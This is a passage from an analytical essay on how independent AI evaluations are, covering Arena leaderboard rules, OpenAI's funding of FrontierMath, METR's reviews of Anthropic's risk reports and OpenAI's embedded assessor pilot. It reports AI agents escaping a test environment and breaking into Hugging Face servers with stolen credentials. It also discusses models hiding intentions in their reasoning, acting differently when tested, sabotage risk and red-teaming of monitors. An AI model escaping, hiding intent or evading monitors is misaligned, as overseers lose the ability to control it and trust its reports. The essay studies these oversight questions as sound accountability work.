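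A developer that knew the questions in advance could bias a safety test too, by training its model to refuse the evaluator's particular requests. The model might still comply with slightly different ones.

### Arena's rules since the dispute

Arena has since tightened some of its rules. Under its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, a developer that wants a score at launch must confirm in writing that the version it tested is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if they differ. This rule directly addresses the problem of Meta's customised model. The site also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had earlier found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing, while the operators listed only 47 as retired.

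Arena now treats scores from private tests as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes after release. New votes reduce the bias because they weren't used to select the model. But if Arena pools them with the old votes, an excess of 15 points falls only to about 7.5 once the two groups are equal in size. Counting only the new votes would remove the excess at once.

The latest version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions of a model, see the results privately and withdraw a version before its score stabilises. Arena also still gives them conversation data from these tests. The policy doesn't require anyone to publish the number of versions tested, so readers can't adjust the scores for it themselves.

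Arena has also become a business with developers among its potential customers. It raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and reported annualised revenue of $30 million after it began selling evaluations, according to the news aggregator PulseAugur. In October 2026 it launched an Alignment Index, which ranks models on failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims to have completed a task, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Developers want to do well on this index, so if they can privately test versions of their models for it, the best-of-ten problem applies unchanged.

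### OpenAI's part in FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. According to Fortune (2025), models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored less than 2% before OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%. Epoch did not reveal that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until around the time of the o3 announcement.

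OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It had the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the funder, and asked for it before the November launch. Even after getting permission, Epoch did not say who owned the problems or could see the answers until one of its contractors complained publicly.

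Most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had believed that only Epoch would use them, according to the contractor's post, which The Decoder described. OpenAI's contract explains why the public learned of the funding late. The mathematicians also learned late, although Epoch acknowledged that it had always been free to tell them that an AI company was paying.

An Epoch director wrote in a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems. Outsiders had no way to check this. As he described it, the promise covered only training, but a developer can benefit from problems in other ways, such as by using them to choose among versions of a model.

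### The gap in o3's score

In April 2025, *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that the released model scored about 10% in Epoch's own test, lower than OpenAI had originally stated.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI's o3 results may have differed from Epoch's because OpenAI used a better scaffold (the software and tools around a model), spent more computing power on each problem, or tested on different problems. OpenAI used an early set of 180 problems, and Epoch used 290. According to BusinessGhana, the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before release, also said that the public version was a different and smaller model.

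The choice of problems can't explain the whole gap between o3's scores. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. If the 290 included all 180 early problems, and all 29 correct answers were on those 180, o3 would have scored 16% on the early set. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the model, tools or computing power, or from chance, and nobody has published a test that separates these causes.

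OpenAI's figure may therefore have accurately described what an expensive version of o3 could do with good tools, though not what customers received. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the higher figure would be more useful, because an independent result from a weaker scaffold would make the model look too safe.

### Held-out problems

A held-out test set is a group of questions whose answers the evaluator keeps from the developer. If a developer has trained on the answers it has, its model should score higher on those problems than on the held-out ones. Epoch now publishes this comparison for some OpenAI models. FrontierMath's hardest problems form a separate group called Tier 4.

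| Model and problems | Solved, OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, which concludes that there is "no evidence of over-fitting". The other two come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, which describes neither difference as statistically significant.

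These results make large-scale cheating unlikely, but they can't rule out a smaller advantage. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, the ten-point difference has a 95% interval of roughly −5 to 25 points. The held-out Tier 4 problems may also be easier. Epoch could check this by comparing how other developers' models do on the same two groups of problems, since those developers have never had the solutions.

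The held-out set for Tiers 1–3 also gives weaker protection than the one for Tier 4. OpenAI has the text of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and lacks only the solutions to 53, which it could pay mathematicians to work out. It doesn't have the 20 held-out problems in Tier 4. But evaluators have to send problems to a model to test it, and the company hosting the model may be able to record them. For data security, Epoch ran one DeepSeek model through another company's servers, which is possible only when a model's weights are public.

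### Funding and access in 2026

OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI now discloses this on the benchmark's pages. There is more evidence of mistakes in the benchmark than of leaked answers. In June 2026, Epoch corrected or removed 42% of the problems because of errors, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

xAI also paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4, but on stricter terms. Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found. It published a Tier 4 score of 2% and noted that technical errors had affected eight of the 48 problems. The contract meant xAI could not block publication of a poor result, though one case can't show that payment has no influence.

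Epoch AI's newer benchmarks avoid leaked answers by using problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* describes a set funded by a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Developers can pay to use the programs that check solutions, but Epoch promises uniform terms and no exclusive access. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) adds 68 open problems that models must settle within a fixed budget, which limits how much a developer can gain by spending more on computing power.

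### Developers' scores against independent ones

Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, using one leading model from each of eight developers. It found no significant difference for any model. The reported scores were 0.7 points higher on average, which could easily be chance. But each comparison could have missed a gap smaller than about four to six points, and one of the eight reported scores came from an outside evaluator whose figure the developer had endorsed.

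*Close, But How Close?* (2026), a much larger study by a fellow of the AI safety research programme SPAR, compared 194 pairs of scores from developers and independent testers that had run the same model on the same benchmark. Developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6), and the gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies.

The larger study also has problems. An AI model did much of the matching, and an audit found 27 methodological issues, including a bias in which model versions the study compared. SPAR's *How We Built This* presents a gap of 0.2 points as typical, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0. Together, the two studies suggest that developers' scores are somewhat higher than independent ones on some benchmarks, but that the gap is small on GPQA Diamond.

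Differences in settings could produce such a gap without any dishonesty. Epoch AI once measured 55% on GPQA Diamond for a Claude model whose developer had reported 65%, and attributed the difference to settings such as the prompt. Even a developer's own figures can change quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% on the day it launched the model, and lowered the previous model's reported rate from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes to give its best estimate of performance.

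Developers often compare their models with rivals without controlling the test conditions. *The Novelty Exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Developers had rerun the rival models under the same conditions for only eight of the reports, and for 22 they had copied at least some of the rivals' scores from other reports. Eight of the 40 reports included at least one test by a third party.

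Researchers are building tools to make these gaps easier to find. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) is a shared database of results and test settings covering 22,235 models, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes labelling each score to show whether the developer, an outsider or both produced it. Readers would still need to know how many other runs the developer had made.

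## METR's assessments of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that tracks the length of tasks AI models can complete, has reviewed Anthropic's private evidence since 2025. Its access has grown from reading a set of documents to working in the company's offices. Few other people can see that evidence, so these reviews are much harder to check than benchmarks on a public model, which outsiders can rerun, as Epoch AI did with o3.

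METR began inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. It is funded by donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts access to their models and free tokens, the units of text that companies charge for.

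The terms of METR's work have changed several times.

| Assessment | Who set the scope | What Anthropic shared | Anthropic's power over METR's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic, which wrote the report under review | Unredacted report, internal critique, answers to questions | Could review the text before publication |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, which wrote the report under review | Survey questions, internal data, answers to questions | Could redact or veto |
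| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | METR, which designed a pilot for four companies | Its most capable internal models, non-public information | Could redact its own information or withdraw, but not veto |
| November 2026 | Anthropic invited METR, which focused on two questions | Internal data on its research, staff interviews | Could redact non-public information |

### Reviewing the developer's own argument

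In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that help cause a later catastrophe. Anthropic asked METR to comment on the argument and on its planned redactions. Anthropic therefore chose the question and assembled most of the evidence, while METR looked for weaknesses.

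Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critique by one of its own teams and sample data from earlier tests, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR also drew up an assurance checklist of assumptions it expected its assessment to depend on. One assumption was that METR had good enough access to elicit roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen from the model. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and explain its answer.

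METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read these answers. It also arranged to interview employees who hadn't read them, to see whether their accounts matched. By the time it published, METR had done only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in five of the available employees knew that a particular answer was false, one interview would have a 20% chance of exposing it, and ten would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

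METR's questions did lead Anthropic to find one mistake. Anthropic's staff read the reasoning that Claude models write before they answer, called the "chain of thought", for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down such intentions, the model may learn to hide them. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. The original answer favoured Anthropic, but it was probably an honest error, since the company corrected it after its own investigation.

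METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. An earlier draft of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR says Anthropic had fixed many of the problems. Readers can't tell from the totals alone how many issues METR dropped because Anthropic had fixed them and how many it dropped because Anthropic had persuaded it to.

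A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic review METR's text before publication, but Anthropic changed nothing. METR informally understood that this review was meant to protect confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions. When METR announced its assessment, it warned that it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the process. The assessment is therefore useful evidence if Anthropic answered in good faith, but it can't establish that Anthropic did.

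In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers five redactions that Anthropic made to the public version. METR thought that publishing these passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, though it wanted part of one passage released.

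METR also marked where private information had changed its judgements. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded the model for seeking power. METR first rated the lack of detail about this scan a significant issue, but downgraded it to minor after Anthropic told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that staff had done a basic check of those. Readers can't verify the private information, but they can see which of METR's judgements depend on it.

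METR again agreed with Anthropic, this time that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it had two main objections. The model might behave well in tests because it recognises them as tests, and Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of its own employees. METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Developers don't have that evidence when deciding whether to release a new model.

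### A survey of 16 employees

METR examined the survey closely in its next review, published in May 2026. The review covered the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on whether Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they could no longer show its limits. Anthropic relied mainly on the survey instead, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

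The key question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 1%. Even if every employee chose that answer, the result couldn't show that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting employees write in any percentage.

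The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees read at the start that Anthropic would use the survey as a main input for "ruling out" a level in the company's safety policy. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered this a minor problem and was more concerned about whether employees could answer the question accurately, because its own randomised trials with software developers had made it sceptical of people's judgements about how AI affects their work.

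Five of the 16 employees at first gave an answer higher than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up selectively with these employees, whose answers implied more risk, and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

Selective follow-up can bias a survey even if every conversation is fair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4 of 16 employees believe a model meets the threshold and 12 don't, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Six employees then say yes, three of them by mistake. If the company follows up with only those six, it corrects the three mistakes and reports three yes answers. But it misses the one employee who said no by mistake. If it had checked all 16, it would have found the true number, which is four.

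METR saw only summaries of the follow-ups. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, and rated this problem as minor too.

METR found that Anthropic had miscounted. Anthropic wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. The correct result was that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. Anthropic told METR that this employee "was clearly answering something different", which may be true, but it had still counted a missing answer as a no.

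METR also objected to Anthropic's broader argument that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate AI research. METR replied that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it, for instance by running every experiment while people chose the overall direction. METR thought Anthropic was probably right to treat AI research as an early indicator for other sciences, but wanted Anthropic to argue for this.

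METR judged the report's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. METR's own tests indicated that the model couldn't do this kind of work, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

### Why METR published two versions

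METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two finished reviews. The original covered Anthropic's report as it stood that day. The updated version assumed that Anthropic would make two expected corrections, disclosing the missing answer and adding the word "modest" to its description of the improvements to the model's tools, so METR removed one significant and one minor issue from it.

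METR (2026) recommends reading the original version. The summary in that version includes the miscount. The updated summary states that METR had no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence, and the updated version mentions the missing answer only in a footnote and an appendix. A corrected report is better for readers, but they also need to know how accurate the developer's reporting was before an outsider checked it. Publishing both versions preserves that information, much as a trial registry preserves the outcome researchers first planned to measure. METR had done the same with its two reviews in March.

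Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the May review and could also veto it, because the two organisations were still piloting the process. Anthropic did neither. METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so a veto would have been hard to keep secret. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

### The option to leave silently

METR had already obtained similar terms in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four. The companies could decide which pieces of their non-public information METR could publish but had no right to approve the public report, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

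However, any company could withdraw without METR telling the public, as long as it did so before approving the use of its information. Readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and then left because it disliked its private report. Unpublished drug trials create the same problem. The option to leave can also give companies influence even if they never use it, because an evaluator who wants them to stay has a reason to avoid upsetting them.

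METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced its decisions. This need was the reason for the silent exit and made METR less willing to contest redactions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It stood by its conclusions and said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

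This is better evidence of pressure on AI evaluators than the second-hand remark from the California lawmaker, because METR was describing its own choices. Those choices favoured the companies, though it is unclear from METR's account whether they changed anything important. An editor might also cut a weak, marginal claim without considering the evaluator's relationship with the companies.

### Six evaluators inside the company

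METR's access also became more direct. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. An Anthropic employee had proposed the project. A METR employee later took part in a similar exercise at OpenAI.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had begun to receive this access. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. It said evaluators would see more of this material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

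Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), describes the team's access as close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors and notes that Anthropic has no veto over METR's published risk analysis.

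### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

By then, METR was already two months into another study at Anthropic, on whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

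METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was for well-specified tasks, which a program or another AI model can grade. METR was very uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the contributions are additive, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

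The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Estimate from the index | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 |

Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The index alone is therefore weak evidence for a figure as high as two. METR had seen more evidence, but Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

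Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable safety concern, but the redactions would also protect the company's competitive advantage, so outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more.

METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk. Its contract also allowed it to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. In the body of the report, it described any other redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

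The table prevents Anthropic from hiding that important evidence is missing, but readers can't use it to check whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly. For example, METR reported finding no bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power or data, that were holding back Anthropic's progress. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get the report, but suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted material.

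The redactions matter more because much of the hidden evidence, as METR acknowledged, had several plausible interpretations, and another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion. METR also had difficulty describing some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On the same day, METR published a review of Anthropic's public August report on this subject. The public report stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested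 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's wording was accurate for that indicator, since 1.97 is less than two, but readers of only the public report could not have known how close to two the estimate was or how unsure Anthropic had been. METR noticed because it could compare the two versions, which is good evidence that access to private documents can reveal slanted reporting.

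METR found that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic did not immediately respond when Chan and Huamani asked about METR's findings.

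### Is METR independent enough?

When Amodei promised employee-like access, he compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. The blogger SE Gyges responded sharply to this comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR was too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove.

Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw. The article gives no example of a friendship changing one of METR's findings. Moore and colleagues' experiment was too small to settle whether knowing a client adds to bias.

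METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. A small team can still find important problems if it gets the right documents, as the comparison of the two August reports showed. But it can't watch a whole company, so if METR didn't mention some part of Anthropic's work, that would be little evidence that the part had no problems.

Gyges also questioned METR's finances. Free tokens are worth money, even if METR never sells them. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which received money from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Gyges suspected that Coefficient had intended the money for METR but couldn't prove it. If the RAND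 grant is part of the $71 million that METR announced in August, it is about a seventh of the total.

The argument about METR's access has more support. No developer has to give METR access, and Anthropic can end the arrangement if it dislikes the results. METR's account of the four-company pilot confirms that it considers such relationships. Unlike a rating agency, METR wouldn't lose fees if Anthropic ended the arrangement, but it would lose access that it needs for much of its research.

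METR disclosed the social ties itself and has never presented itself as the equivalent of a bank supervisor. In an earlier statement about its role, it said it hadn't intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving personal views, partly agreed with the critics. Cotra argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Cotra wanted companies to publish the evidence instead of asking people to trust an evaluator's private judgement.

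Anthropic said evaluators should understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong, own no shares in the company they evaluate, and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets this standard on fees, but any evaluator working on a developer's premises depends on that developer operationally to some degree. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said repeatable tests also matter, EconoTimes reported. Nobody can repeat METR's November analysis from the public report alone.

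### What critical findings can prove

METR has publicly criticized Anthropic on several points, including the inadequate evidence, the miscount and the understated acceleration. The agreements therefore allowed serious criticism, and Anthropic could have vetoed at least one critical review but let METR publish it.

METR could make these criticisms and still be biased. If it found seven significant problems in a report where an impartial reviewer would have found ten, its review would look tough but still be too lenient. Similarly, S&P's ratings rose on average after issuers began to pay it, though it still rated some bonds poorly.

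In four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, METR criticised the company's reasoning but agreed that the risk was low. The simplest explanation is that the risk really was low, but the results would look the same if METR were more willing to criticise Anthropic's arguments than to reject its conclusions.

It is also unclear which result Anthropic would have preferred in November. Faster progress could trigger warnings under its safety policy and support calls for regulation. But the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news that its models were improving twice as fast. The finding therefore can't simply count as one METR published against Anthropic's interests.

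A second evaluator with no ties to Anthropic could provide a better test by reviewing the same private evidence without seeing METR's conclusions. A single disagreement might only reflect a difference in judgement. If the second evaluator kept finding more serious problems than METR did over several reports, METR would probably have been too lenient. Both would need to publish the reviews they wrote before Anthropic responded to either.

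## OpenAI's pilot of embedded assessments

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements to embed four outside organisations in the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They have different tasks, so they won't repeatedly review the same evidence, which could reveal whether an evaluator is lenient. But some have published detailed accounts of the limits on their work, which show where OpenAI could influence the results.

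### OpenAI's earlier contracts

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company worked with outside testers a year before the pilot. It offered all of them compensation, in money or free use of its models, though some declined. No compensation depended on the results. The testers signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

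Sample contract clauses required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research based on their work. The contract's terms counted as OpenAI's confidential information, as did anything testers produced with a model that was still unreleased on the planned publication date. A tester who found a danger in an unreleased model therefore needed OpenAI's permission to publish the finding or describe these restrictions.

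A fee independent of the result doesn't guarantee neutrality, because agents paid a flat fee were also biased in Moore and colleagues' experiment.

Some of OpenAI's practices made the tests stronger. It gave cybersecurity and biology testers versions of its models with and without safeguards, and let several organisations read the models' chains of thought. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, it trained them to be dangerous so that it could estimate the worst a malicious user could achieve. Outside reviewers recommended changes to this method, although OpenAI chose the question and ran the experiments. OpenAI adopted some of the changes and published its reasons for rejecting the others, so readers could judge them for themselves.

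### Six days at OpenAI and a promise of more

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate for six days. Critics said OpenAI gave METR too little time and access (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists three investigators, so the team had at most 18 person-days.

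On 12 September, after Anthropic had promised to let evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Ten days later OpenAI published its priorities and principles for such work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that assessors would examine the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that an activity's risks are under control, and test whether its safeguards withstand attack. Developers would get time to fix problems before assessors published them, and could request redactions.

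Delaying a report makes sense when publishing it would show attackers a weakness that hasn't been fixed, provided the assessor also reports what it found before the fix, as METR did in some of its reviews of Anthropic.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, explained why it wanted employee-level access. Outsiders have usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. A model in use inside the company could also sabotage its successor before outsiders had tested either one. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do this kind of work. The argument is still sound, since a test at the end of development can't show what a model did beforehand.

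The next day, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators test specific safety claims by the developer and report publicly on the results. It warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers ignored their findings. Apollo published these principles before it announced the pilot, so readers can compare the two.

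### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Between Altman's pledge and the pilot, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had violated its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Nolan wrote that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Nolan also cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information under investigation concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

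Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI said it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no further detail. He also wrote that talking to METR was his job. Chan reported that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo, had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material and had kept his managers informed. Wang said she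 had accidentally opened a sensitive email because OpenAI's IT staff had failed to remove her access to an executive's inbox, and that she had reported it within minutes.

Each side has an interest in having its own version believed, and OpenAI has not said exactly what the three did wrong. Both accounts could be partly right. Korbak may have told METR more than OpenAI wanted, under rules that didn't make clear what he could say.

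Charlie Bullock, a lawyer whom Nolan quotes, said that California law protects employees who report concerns to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company, but not those who disclose information to private organisations. He thought the law probably shouldn't protect employees who do that. An employee who speaks to an outside evaluator therefore depends on the employer's permission.

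Nobody has measured whether the dismissals changed what employees tell evaluators. The letter describes former colleagues as afraid to speak, but the people who wrote it had already left the company. It is still reasonable to expect employees to say less when they are unsure what could get them fired. An evaluator would then learn less about problems that don't appear in the documents the company provides. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside organisations, which would help whichever account is correct.

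They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR or to restrict outside evaluators. OpenAI signed up METR again in November, but on narrower terms than Altman had promised.

### Four organisations with different tasks

OpenAI announced the four partners on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table uses OpenAI's descriptions of the work, as Mowshowitz quotes them, and announcements by Apollo and Transluce. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in its training.

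| Assessor | Task | Access | Time | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Find out whether models work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Six people for four months | Unclear |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to find and fix problems in training | Model internals, using Goodfire's own software | Unclear | Unclear |
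| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Unclear | METR takes no money from AI companies |
| Transluce | Assess OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks | None |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results, and can accidentally reward cheating. OpenAI chose the training run that METR is studying, but it chose the largest one, which is hard to criticise. METR can set its own priorities within that run and design its own experiments. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

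Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements, though it also plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work, and mentioned a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check in the same way as a report that outsiders write for outside readers.

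Apollo will have far more time than the team that investigated the Hugging Face incident. If all six people work full-time for four months, they will have roughly 500 person-days, compared with at most 18 for that team. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on several studies of deceptive models. That experience should help Apollo find problems, but the two organisations also have a relationship to protect.

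OpenAI's announcement also covers disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Transluce's terms show how OpenAI vets an assessor's staff and redacts its reports, but it is less clear how OpenAI does so for METR and Goodfire.

### Transluce's terms

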